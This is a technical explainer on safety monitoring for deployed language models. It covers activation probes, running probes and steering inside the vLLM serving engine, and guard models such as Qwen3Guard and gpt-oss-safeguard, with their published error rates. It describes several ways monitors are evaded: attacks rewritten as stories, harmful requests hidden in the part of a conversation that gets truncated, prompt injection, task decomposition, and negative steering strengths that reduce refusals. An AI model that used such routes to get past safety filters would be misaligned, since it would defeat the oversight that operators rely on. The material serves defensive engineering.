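To set thresholds and to compare classifiers, the researchers combined all the error rates *eᵢ* into a weighted average:

*E = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ / Σ wᵢ*

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, so one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. These weights make sense for a product in which almost every prompt is harmless, but a company that serves only vetted security researchers might want the reverse.

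An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The resulting thresholds produced very few false alarms but let too many attacks through, so the researchers raised the weight to 5. The selected design missed 9.96% of the long attacks with the old weight and 3.03% with the new one.

The change probably also explains a contradiction in the paper. The researchers write that a version of the rolling-means probe, scored with MultiMax when in use, "outperforms all LLMs", but in the main table its error is 2.50%, worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21%. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that their best probes are comparable to these two models and better than the smaller Flash-Lite, which the table supports. Changing a single weight was enough to change which classifier came first. With the old weights, the selected probe scored 0.88%, ahead of Pro at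 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%, so the stronger claim may be left over from an earlier draft.

The weighted errors are also hard to reproduce. If the long harmless prompts count as ordinary prompts, the published weights and the nine published error rates give 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. The paper reports 2.64% and 2.04%. Some of the nine rates may combine several datasets with weights of their own, which could explain the difference. Flash still has the lower error, but an engineer couldn't check her own implementation against the reported errors.

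In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Engels has since recommended a language model over a probe for most classification tasks. The exceptions are tasks where cost and speed matter, and problems such as deception, where the model's output may not be trustworthy. This seems right for a small company with little traffic. A prompted model needs no access to activations and no training data, and in the Gemini tests it handled long prompts without special treatment.

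### The cascade and the attacks that remain

Google's researchers also combined the selected probe with prompted Flash in a cascade. The system accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to Flash. This probe can therefore flag a prompt by itself, whereas Anthropic's can only let an exchange through or pass it on for another check.

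The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test data, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. The cost is also unclear. An appendix gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the same setting as about 3%, not 8%. The introduction describes a cascade that beats Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending it about 2% of prompts if all prompts cost the same. All of these shares come from test data with far more attacks than real traffic contains, so an engineer would have to measure the share on her own traffic.

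Neither the probe nor the cascade solves the problem of attackers who adapt. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as a story with the harmful request inside it. A language model checked that the rewriting hadn't made the request harmless, by confirming that Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the one a version without safety training gave to the original request. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, and Flash missed 20.65%. These figures are for only one rewrite per attack, so a determined attacker would do better. In separate tests, simply trying again worked about as well as letting the attacker learn from its failures.

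### What an outsider can reuse

The paper includes formulas, the main training settings and pseudocode for the best design from AlphaEvolve. It doesn't mention any release of code, training data or trained probes. The Gemini probes, like Anthropic's, would be useless on other models, but releasing the hard negatives and long test prompts would help anyone building a filter for hacking requests.

The researchers repeated part of the work on an open model, Gemma-2 9B, with public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The test prompts resembled the training prompts, and the plain attention probe did slightly better than the rolling-means version (0.983 against 0.979). Rolling means are therefore a good default only where users send much longer prompts than the probe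 saw in training.

Their linear probe scored only 0.81 on these datasets, while a linear probe from earlier research scored 0.95. The researchers attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. The linear probes in the Gemini comparison may have had the same problem, though better training wouldn't stop a long prompt from diluting an average.

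The choice of layer is harder to judge because Kramár and colleagues took activations from halfway through the model and report no comparison with other layers. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) point out that a probe's success can depend on this choice. They avoided choosing a layer by training small add-ons to the model that can draw on the whole conversation at every layer.

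Oldfield and colleagues mainly asked whether a monitor needs the activations from the original run. If it doesn't, an engineer whose serving engine doesn't provide those activations could run the conversation through the model again later. On four open models, monitors that read a rerun in a different format did almost as well as those that read the original, losing at most 0.014 AUROC relative to the best alternative. But the researchers trained a separate monitor for each format, so their result supports training and deploying on reruns but doesn't show that a monitor trained on one format will work on another.

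Some differences between training and deployment are harmless. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three open models, then changed the numerical precision and the number of prompts the GPU processed together. Only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed. Probes that read replies were less stable because tiny rounding differences sometimes led the model to write different words. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of the verdicts changed. The combination of Gemma-3-4B and a 16-bit format called fp16 failed completely because activations in the middle and later layers grew too large for the format and became invalid numbers. The probes in this study classified film reviews and spam, so the percentages may not carry over to hacking requests, but a release could warn about the fp16 problem in one line.

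Google has put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work. They publish no error rates from live traffic. The paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgements name another 15 people who worked on adding probes to the product.

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced probes for detecting cyber misuse of Claude Opus 4.6. The probes read the activations while the model writes its reply, which the Gemini study left for future work. The researchers give no error rates either, but they warn that blocking traffic in real time will interfere with legitimate research and some defensive work.

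## Running probes and steering inside a serving engine

A probe that checks replies as the model writes them has to run inside the software that serves the model to users. For the engineer with the Llama-3.1-8B probe, that software is vLLM. On her workstation she got the activations with a hook, a Python function that receives a chosen layer's output each time the layer finishes running. This takes a few lines in PyTorch, the library in which most open models are written. The same code fails in vLLM for several reasons, sometimes without an error message.

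### One table for every user's tokens

The Transformers library keeps each prompt's activations separate, so the last eight tokens are easy to find. vLLM uses dynamic batching, also called continuous batching. Each forward pass (one run through the model's layers) processes tokens from all requests in progress. The engine flattens these tokens into a single table with one row per token (Blum, Silberstein and David, *OrigaMI*, 2026).

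Suppose a 500-token prompt arrives while the model is writing replies to two other users. The prompt adds 500 rows and each reply adds one, so the table has 502 rows and 4,096 columns. If the prompt comes first, the last eight rows hold six of its tokens and one from each reply. The engineer's hook would average all eight and return a plausible score that mixes three conversations.

Long prompts cause another problem because vLLM can process them in pieces, which is called chunked prefill. If the pieces are 2,048 tokens long, a 10,000-token prompt takes five passes, and the hook runs five times. A probe that pools scores over the whole prompt must then carry its partial result from one pass to the next.

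Prefix caching is harder to notice. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. The engine processes that text once and stores the results for reuse in a region of GPU memory called the KV cache. Later passes produce no activations for those tokens, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt would leave them out. A request without steering could also reuse a beginning that the engine processed with steering. Blum and his coauthors' own system for running such methods in vLLM, also named OrigaMI, can't yet apply different interventions to requests that share a cached beginning.

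### Models split across GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU. With tensor parallelism, several GPUs each do part of the work of every layer and then combine their results. Afterwards each GPU holds an identical copy of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. A probe can read any copy, but a steering vector has to be added to all of them, or the GPUs will continue from different numbers.

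Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, possibly in different machines. A probe that reads layers 10 and 50 may have to collect its inputs from two GPUs. vLLM usually runs a separate worker process for each GPU, so the hook has to be installed in the workers, not in the program that sends the requests.

### Recorded operations

Python normally starts each GPU operation individually. When the model is writing replies, each operation is so short that the GPU can spend much of its time waiting for the next one. To avoid this, vLLM records the operations of a forward pass at startup as a CUDA graph and replays them in later passes. A replay repeats the same operations at the same memory addresses without running any Python, so the engineer's hook doesn't run.

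She could turn the recordings off and run in what engineers call eager mode, but this can make generation much slower. Blum and colleagues tested nnsight and TransformerLens, two popular research tools that always run in eager mode. Both let a researcher read or change almost any value inside a model with a little Python. Steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the average time between output tokens by 154% with nnsight and 443% with TransformerLens, compared with 1.2% with OrigaMI. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, but they attribute the slowdown to starting every operation from Python, which is built into how these tools work.

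A method can also run inside the recording if it consists only of GPU operations that use memory reserved in advance. Steering then becomes

*hᵢ′ = hᵢ + mᵢ · α · v*

where *hᵢ* is row *i* of the table, *v* the steering vector, *α* the strength, and *mᵢ* is 1 for rows whose request should be steered and 0 for the others. The operation is the same in every pass. Before each replay, the software only has to write the new values of *m* into the reserved memory. OrigaMI uses a similar table of ones and zeros to choose which methods act on which requests.

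Attention scores, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones, are still unavailable because vLLM uses a faster algorithm that discards them before they reach the GPU's main memory. Blum and colleagues modified the algorithm to keep the largest scores. This reduced throughput by 5.2% on long prompts, while recomputing the scores reduced it by 19.9%.

Reading a model's internal values can change its output. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. Copying the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, but copying the attention queries and keys changed it slightly, because the copy forced the software to round numbers it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. Engineers comparing a server's output with a reference should expect these small differences.

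### How much data to move

In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for one token take up 8 KB per layer, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about 8 MB for one layer and 262 MB for all 32. At 100 such prompts a second, exporting every layer would require 26 GB per second of bandwidth, most of what a PCIe 4.0 connection between a GPU and the rest of the machine can carry.

The engineer's probe needs far less data, only 64 KB for eight tokens at one layer. If the GPU computes the score, only a few bytes have to leave it, so it makes sense to run a fixed probe on the GPU, where the activations already are. Researchers more often export the activations because they want to try many probes on them later.

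Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, a tool that exports activations by copying them into a separate buffer on the GPU and sending them to the CPU in the background. They report a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% for offline batches and about 6% for live serving under moderate load. When the GPU produces activations faster than the connection can carry them, the operator can either slow the model down or skip exporting activations for some requests. Skipping a few is harmless in most research, but a safety filter would leave those requests unchecked.

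### What vLLM can do without a plug-in

vLLM's own export feature came from work on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks several at once. Some draft models use the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass activations between models. Schmitt-Ulms explains how the developers reused it. The user configures a dummy draft model, which proposes nothing useful and simply stores the activations it receives in its own part of the KV cache. Another component then saves them to a file. This design works with prefix caching, because the engine stores the activations alongside the other cached values.

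The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction saved activations only for prompts. According to the June 2026 documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, users can now request the reply's activations too. The operator has to turn off chunked prefill, and chooses which layers to save when starting the server. Each request returns the path to a file containing the activations and token IDs. Anyone who can read the file can recover the text of the prompt, so the engineer has to delete these files promptly.

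This is enough for her prompt probe. Her software can send each prompt with a limit of one output token, read the file, calculate the score, and send the prompt again for a full answer if the score is low enough. With prefix caching, the second request should reuse most of the computation from the first. But the file for a 1,000-token prompt is 125 times as large as the part she needs. A probe that reads replies this way also can't stop a reply halfway, because the file's path arrives with the finished output.

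Layer numbering can also cause errors. To save the last layer's output in vLLM, the user passes the model's total number of layers, which implies that the number *k* means the output after *k* layers. If so, Tsatsos's layer 17, counted from zero, would be 18 in vLLM. According to the documentation, the last layer's activations are not normalised, so a probe trained on normalised activations would receive inputs on the wrong scale.

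vLLM's built-in export doesn't change activations. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), a presentation at the ICML machine learning conference, lists activation steering among the things that vLLM can't do by itself. Ko and Chen reviewed more than 600 papers and estimated that the built-in export supports 12% of the methods and that IBM's plug-in supports 100%. They are developers of the plug-in, and a perfect score is suspicious, but the 12% is consistent with a feature designed for draft models.

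### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed to run probes and steering on models too large for most research tools. This need led to Cooney's *vLLM-lens* (2026), a plug-in for the serving engine vLLM. One command installs it, and vLLM then loads it automatically. Users add an argument to a request to specify which layers' activations to return or which steering vectors to add.

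vLLM-Lens solves the problem of mixed rows with records that vLLM already keeps. For the batch of 502 rows, vLLM has a list of boundaries (0, 500, 501, 502) and a list of the three request IDs in the same order. The plug-in's hook looks up which requests asked for something and takes only their rows. If the new prompt asked for activations, it copies rows 0 to 499, and if one of the replies asked for steering, it adds the vector to that reply's row alone. Probes, steering and ordinary requests can therefore share a batch. On models split by tensor parallelism, it copies activations from one GPU and steers on all of them.

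It then compresses the activations without loss and keeps them in the processor's memory until the reply is complete. This suits research and safety testing, but a filter that has to interrupt a reply would need more code.

In the developers' benchmark, each tool generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, an older model from Meta, and returned the activations of every token at one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Transformers, 10.6 times faster than the version of nnsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, which extracted no activations.

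The developers note that they ran every test on the cluster for which they had tuned their own plug-in. They used default settings for the other tools and, where necessary, searched for a batch size that fitted in memory. A faster version of nnsight was already in development. In a provisional test, it matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four.

The 20% may not apply to the engineer's server either. Ordinary PyTorch hooks can't run inside a replayed CUDA graph, and the slowdown from running without the graph depends on the workload. With a 30-billion-parameter model and a full batch, the GPU does a lot of arithmetic per operation, so delays between operations matter less than they would for an 8-billion-parameter model with a few users. The workload seems to matter a lot, since TransformerLens was more than 50 times slower than plain vLLM in this benchmark but only about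 five times slower in Blum's, which measured the time between tokens.

The advantage of vLLM-Lens is clearest on very large models. Its developers evaluated three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on four machines with four GPUs each. But the plug-in reads and changes only the residual stream, so anyone who needs another value has to edit the source code, which the developers say coding agents can do fairly easily. Companies can use and modify the plug-in under its MIT licence.

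### IBM's vLLM Hook

David Cox, who leads IBM's research on AI foundations, asked the company's researchers whether their techniques worked on vLLM. The researchers published version 0 of their plug-in, vLLM Hook, in March 2026.

The plug-in separates the general code from the details of each method. A worker reads or changes values inside vLLM, and an analyzer turns saved values into a result, such as a risk score. A configuration file specifies how both work for a particular model. Ko and colleagues give the example of detecting prompt injection, in which text from a document or website is meant to override the developer's instructions. The method measures the share of attention that goes to the original instruction in selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens to draw on. A low share suggests an attack. The configuration file for this example names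 the model, Granite 3.1 8B, lists 41 heads by layer and position, and limits saving to the last token's queries.

This is a useful format for sharing a method, because another engineer couldn't guess the 41 pairs of numbers. Someone still has to find them for each new model, and IBM's project doesn't cover that step. The example also doesn't give a vLLM version, error rates or a threshold for the risk score, so an engineer could install the detector correctly and still not know when to block a prompt.

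Version 1, described in a report dated November 2026, changed how the plug-in connects to the engine. Version 0 replaced vLLM's GPU worker with a modified copy. In version 1, vLLM adds the plug-in's code to its standard worker through an official extension point, which should make the plug-in easier to maintain. By default, the workers now reserve fixed memory and put their operations inside the CUDA graphs. Ordinary hooks are still available, but only in eager mode. Code written for version 0 needs changes, since even the main class has a new name. Version 1 also requires vLLM's newer V2 model runner, which recent releases use by default.

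Ko and colleagues describe the overhead of version 1 as "small" but give no figure. The available measurements are for version 0. Ko and Chen report that a test with Granite took 1.060 seconds without detection and 1.072 seconds with it, an increase of about 1%. Using the same model a second time as a separate detector took 1.153 seconds. In a steering test with another model, vLLM took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering, while Transformers took 25.1 seconds.

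These figures are hard to reconcile with the slowdown from eager mode in Blum's tests. If version 0 relied on ordinary hooks, as its design suggests, the comparison runs may have been in eager mode too, or the tests may have been too small to show the difference. The presentation doesn't give the GPU or the number of simultaneous requests. The engineer should measure version 1 on her own server, with CUDA graphs on in both runs.

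The plug-in's one clear advantage over vLLM's built-in export for her probe is that it can save only the last token's activations. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project's repository page, reports that the delay in this mode doesn't grow with prompt length. But her probe averages activations over eight tokens, so she would have to check whether the worker can save exactly those, and write a small extension if it can't.

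### EasySteer

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) at Zhejiang University built EasySteer, a steering library, on vLLM. It uses a list of layer names from different model families to wrap each layer when the model loads, and adds a steering vector to the layer's output. Users can restrict steering to certain tokens or positions, or combine several vectors.

The researchers claim that EasySteer is 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than existing tools. They measured this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, steering all 28 layers in large batches with replies of up to 2,048 tokens. EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, against 653 for the pyreft library and 317 for the repeng library. The steering vectors were all zeros. This is a sensible way to compare speed, because the GPU does the same additions as it would with real vectors, but the replies don't change in length.

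Most of the speedup comes from vLLM's batching. When each tool handled one request at a time, EasySteer was only about twice as fast, generating 57 tokens per second compared with 28 for pyreft and 35 for repeng. The slowdown relative to plain vLLM also depends on batch size. Applying three vectors at every layer reduced throughput by 9% to 19% in large batches, but by 34% for single requests with short replies. A company with few simultaneous users would be closer to the single-request case.

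The developers of each tool tested it on a different task, so their results don't show which is fastest.

| Tool | Test | Slowdown against plain vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Read one layer for every token, 30B model | About 20% |
| vLLM Hook, version 0 | Detect prompt injection, 8B model | 1% |
| EasySteer | Steer all layers with one vector, large batches, 1.5B model | 6.5% to 12.3% |
| OrigaMI | Nine methods, run one at a time, on up to four models | 1.84% on average |

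Blum and colleagues also compared EasySteer with OrigaMI. The two systems had similarly low overheads for simple steering with a single vector, which EasySteer can run inside a CUDA graph. For more complicated steering, EasySteer divides the graph and runs part of the work from Python, which can reduce throughput by up to 39%.

EasySteer also comes with a library of ready-made vectors and examples in eight areas, including safety, truthfulness, reasoning and personality. The other tools mostly leave users to make their own. Each example covers the data, how to calculate and use the vector, and the expected behaviour, so an engineer can check that steering works on her server before making her own vector.

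### Can a steering vector have a default strength?

vLLM Hook takes the steering strength from a configuration file, and vLLM-Lens takes it as an argument. Whoever releases a steering vector could supply a value, but the same value can have very different effects in different settings.

One reason is scale. Suppose *v* has length 2. At a layer where activations have length 10, a strength of 1 adds a vector a fifth as long as the activations. At a later layer where activations have length 50, it adds one only a twenty-fifth as long. vLLM-Lens has a setting that matches the vector's size to that of the activations. A release can achieve the same thing by defining the strength as a ratio *r*:

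*h′ = h + r · (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · v*

where *‖h‖* and *‖v‖* are the lengths of the activations and the vector. With *r* = 0.1, the addition is always a tenth as long as the activations.

The number of layers matters just as much. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector added at one layer is still there at the next. Adding *α · v* at all 28 layers of a model puts up to 28 times as much of it into the stream as adding it at one, not counting changes in the layers' own outputs. A reported strength therefore tells the reader very little unless the report also lists the layers.

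Even with these details fixed, the benefit varies between models. Xu and colleagues tested steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One way of calculating a steering vector raised multiple-choice accuracy by 12.1 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B but by only 4.2 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. LoReFT, which trains a small correction to the activations instead of using a fixed vector, raised the accuracy of Qwen's written answers from 27.2% to 33.4% but lowered their fluency score from 3.9 to 3.1. On Llama, it raised accuracy by one percentage point and lowered fluency from 5.4 to 4.6. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figures would probably use LoReFT on both models.

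Some side effects appear only in conversations that the developer didn't test. In EasySteer's demonstration, a vector for happiness makes a model describe the loss of a pet as "a very special and joyful occasion". The vector worked as intended, but nobody would want that effect in this conversation. A developer who chose a default by testing only cheerful or neutral prompts would not have found the problem.

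*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering varied widely between prompts and was often the opposite of the one intended. A higher strength is likely to make the result worse for prompts that respond this way, so no single default strength can suit every prompt. The study covers simple vectors, and later methods try to limit the damage by steering only when a condition holds. In Blum and colleagues' example, the software compares the activations at layer 12 with a stored vector and adds a refusal vector at later layers only if they are similar enough. Most harmless prompts are then not steered, but the developer has to choose a similarity threshold as well as a strength.

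A steering vector can still have a useful default strength if its developer treats that strength as a test result for one model. The release would give the strength, layers, token positions and formula, and report how the vector affects ordinary conversations at several strengths, including one that is clearly too high. An engineer could then start at the tested strength and know which way to adjust it. She would also have to recalibrate any probe that reads a later layer, because steering changes the activations the probe reads.

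The engineer should not let her users adjust the steering strength. A negative value reverses the effect, so a vector that makes the model refuse more often can also make it refuse less often. Both vLLM Hook and vLLM-Lens accept steering settings as part of a request, which is convenient for research but dangerous on a public server. She has to remove those settings from outside requests before the requests reach the engine. Similarly, clients of vLLM can't choose where the server saves exported activations unless the operator allows it.

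## Guard models: what has to come with the weights

A guard model avoids most of these problems with serving engines because it reads text instead of activations. The developer has already published the trained weights, so an engineer can start the model in vLLM with a single command and send it every prompt before her chat model answers. But the guard model only outputs text. To get a safety decision from it, she also needs the instructions that surround the prompt, a definition of harm, and code that turns the model's answer into an action.

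### One request through Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters and a licence that permits commercial use. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one variant that judges a complete prompt or reply and another, called Stream, that scores a reply token by token while the chat model writes it. The first is simpler to deploy because it runs like any other language model. Qwen also lists the minimum versions of two serving engines that can run it, which many research releases leave out.

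Suppose a user writes "Tell me how to make a bomb." The engineer's software passes this to the guard model as an ordinary chat message. The chat template that comes with the weights inserts the message into a much longer instruction, which explains the task, defines nine categories of harm and specifies the answer's format. In vLLM's short set-up guide, *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*, the model answers this request with two lines, "Safety: Unsafe" and "Categories: Violent".

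Her code then has to find the word after "Safety:", and Qwen publishes a search pattern for this. The word can be "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Controversial", which means that whether the content is harmful depends on the context or the application. In strict mode the code treats controversial content as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. The choice of mode is the closest thing the model has to a threshold. The engineer then decides how to act on the result. She might block unsafe prompts and send controversial ones to a person or a larger model.

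To check a reply, the engineer sends the prompt and the reply together. The template then uses a different instruction, and the model adds a third line that indicates whether the reply was a refusal.

The controversial label has an unusual origin. The Qwen team had few borderline examples, so it split its training data into two halves and trained two models on each, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and an example on which the models disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore marks the space between two boundaries that the team positioned by choosing the mix of examples, and an engineer shouldn't assume that it matches what her own users would find controversial. (Anyone repeating this should also notice that the report seems to have swapped the two recipes. It observes that extra safe examples make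 a model more permissive, then lists the strict model as the one with extra safe examples.)

### A written policy instead of fixed categories

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks content against a policy the engineer writes, and has no built-in list of harms. The engineer sends the policy as the system message and the content as the user message. The model reasons about the policy, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents it as a research preview in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters.

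OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short examples near the boundary. TritonAI, a service of the University of California San Diego, gives a much smaller worked example. Its only rule is that a request violates the policy if it asks for credentials or secret keys. The test message is "Send me the production API key", and the code prints the category "secrets" if the model reports a violation. An engineer could copy this and have a working filter within an hour, but she would not know its error rates.

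Changing the policy takes only an edit, whereas adding a category to Qwen3Guard would normally require further training. But the model that reads the policy is slower, because it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. If it writes 300 tokens at 150 tokens a second, the user waits two seconds before the chat model starts. In its guide, OpenAI recommends using classifiers that need less compute to select the content worth checking, as it does itself. It also expects a classifier trained on thousands of examples to do better than the reasoning model on the task it was trained for.

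The guide also gives a default for policy length. The model can handle about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggest that 400 to 600 work best, and putting several policies in one prompt slightly lowers accuracy. To check a 200-token message, the model reads 700 tokens with a 500-token policy and 10,200 with a 10,000-token policy, over 14 times as many. Prefix caching would save most of the extra work because the policy is the same for every message.

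The policy determines what the model flags, so it is as much a part of the classifier as the weights are. OpenAI has released a set of policies for products used by teenagers, which cover subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. Developers who use them don't have to write these difficult policies themselves, but the policies still have to fit the surrounding code. The sample policy in the guide asks for "VALID" or "INVALID", while the guide's own template asks for 0 or 1. Code written for one format can't read the other, and a substring search for "VALID" will also match "INVALID".

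### Failures without an error message

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b warns that the model won't work correctly outside its "harmony" prompt format. vLLM applies this format automatically to chat messages, but engineers who send plain text have to apply it themselves. With Qwen3Guard, omitting the prompt format would remove the instruction to classify, so the model might answer the user's question instead. Its output would then have no "Safety:" line, and code that blocks a prompt only when it finds "Unsafe" would let every prompt through.

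The code that reads the guard's answer can fail too. NVIDIA supplies a parser that looks for keywords and treats "yes" as unsafe, which is correct if the prompt asks whether a message breaks the rules. If the prompt asks whether the message is acceptable, the same parser would block good messages and pass bad ones, so NVIDIA tells users to rewrite the parser when they change the prompt. Pydantic documents a similar problem in its Python library for AI agents, where a guard function returns true to allow content and false to block it. If the function returns the label "unsafe" instead, the content goes through, because Python treats any non-empty text as true. The library now prints a warning when this happens and will raise an error in a future release.

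The input to a guard model also has to specify who wrote the text. If an engineer sends Qwen3Guard a chatbot's reply as if it were a user's message, the model classifies it as a request rather than as a response. Aleph Alpha, a company that has built Llama Guard into its platform, uses a separate template for classifying replies. It advises callers to include the user's original prompt so that the reply is classified in context.

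Category names and codes are not standard either. In Meta's Llama Guard, the code S14 stands for code interpreter abuse. In one NVIDIA guard model it stands for "Other", and in another for "Manipulation". If a team's software routes alerts by code alone, switching guard models would misdirect the alerts without any visible error.

How a guard model defines its categories matters more than what it calls them. Qwen3Guard's sexual category covers any sexual imagery or references featuring individuals. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that lists a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as safe. The second definition would suit a publisher of romance novels much better. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark built from written safety policies, notes that one risk category can have different implications in different domains. Fixed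 lists can also miss a danger altogether. For example, a chatbot that tells a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy may put them at risk of arrest, but the advice looks harmless under a generic policy.

Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is another setting to check. vLLM's guide sets Qwen3Guard's limit to 32,768 tokens, far less than many chat models accept. An engineer who shortens long conversations to fit has to do so before applying the template, because cutting text afterward may remove the guard's instructions. An attacker who knows which part of the conversation she drops can put the harmful request there.

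Language coverage is harder to check because a guard will return a verdict on text in any language. The Qwen team advertises support for 119 languages and dialects, but 13 of them make up over 94% of the training data. The other 106 share about 67,000 examples, an average of roughly 630 each. For most languages, then, the guard probably relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned before it was trained as a guard.

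Policies have the same problem as prompts. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, from the company Mozilla.ai, three chat models answered 30 questions about asylum in English and in Farsi. Three guards with customisable policies then scored every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under its Farsi translation. The policy's language shouldn't affect the score, but with a guard called Glider it changed the score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of the answers, depending on the chat model. Glider ran only once, so some of this may be random variation. A guard based on GPT-5-nano, which ran three times, changed its yes-or-no verdict for 10% to 21% of the answers. FlowJudge's scores almost never changed by two points or more, but it gave high scores to nearly everything.

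The guards' written explanations were not reliable. Glider, for example, criticised one answer for misusing several terms that didn't appear in it. An engineer who requires reasons from gpt-oss-safeguard should sample some and compare them with the content they describe.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine. QuantFactory, a third party, published *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF*, a quantised copy of the smallest Qwen3Guard, with the original model card. Any accuracy results on that card are for the original weights. Rounding the weights can flip a borderline verdict, and the output will still be just as well formed. An engineer can run a few hundred labelled prompts through both versions and count the verdicts that change.

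### Error rates on other data

Mozilla.ai, which developed none of the models, ran several guards through the same software on six public datasets, using each guard's own rule for pass or fail. The results are on its pages for *Qwen3Guard*, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, *Llama Guard* and *ShieldGemma*, the last of which is Google's guard. Two of the datasets, XSTest and OR-Bench, supply harmless prompts that look harmful. For the others, Mozilla.ai reports the F1 score,

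*F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)*

where *P* is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful and *R* is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags.

| Guard | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | F1, WildGuardMix | F1, Aegis | F1, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 12.8% | 81.4% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 10.0% | 43.9% | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
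| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 12.6% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| ShieldGemma | 10.8% | 13.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

An engineer who chose by F1 on WildGuardMix or Aegis would pick Qwen3Guard, the guard with by far the most false alarms on OR-Bench. Mozilla.ai's software uses strict mode by default, which counts every controversial verdict as a flag and probably explains some of the 81.4%. Mozilla.ai doesn't state which model sizes it tested. It also doesn't give the policies it wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma, so readers can't tell how much of the 43.9% is due to the model and how much to the policy.

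The false positive rate depends on the data. *Exstill* (2026) reports a larger test of 72,229 items in six languages, in which gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless content. The developers' own guard flagged 9.8%. Because the developers were comparing their guard with competitors, its lead needs independent confirmation, but the figures for the other models are a useful second measurement. An engineer whose traffic is nearly all harmless can't take her false positive rate from any of these tests.

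The choice of mode also affects published scores. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter version an average F1 of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, compared with 87.0 for an earlier guard, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. Qwen3Guard's average uses whichever mode did better on each dataset, according to a note to the results. Switching from strict to loose mode raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis. An engineer has to choose one mode for all her traffic, and the average is then 86.2 in strict mode or 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard's. On replies, even the smallest Qwen3Guard scores higher than the other guards in the report in either mode.

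Guard models' results carried over least well to a different kind of attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested guards on decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps, and on prompt injection. It used the probability of the verdict token as a score and set a threshold that flagged at most about 10% of harmless cases. Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the decomposition attacks but only 49% of the injections. Qwen3Guard caught 69% of the decomposition attacks and 24% of the injections. Qwen3Guard's list of categories includes attempts to override a model's system prompt, so an engineer who read it could easily have expected the guard to handle injections.

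In the same study, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the decomposition attacks with its own categories and 89% with a list of categories written for the benchmark. The change made little difference on injections.

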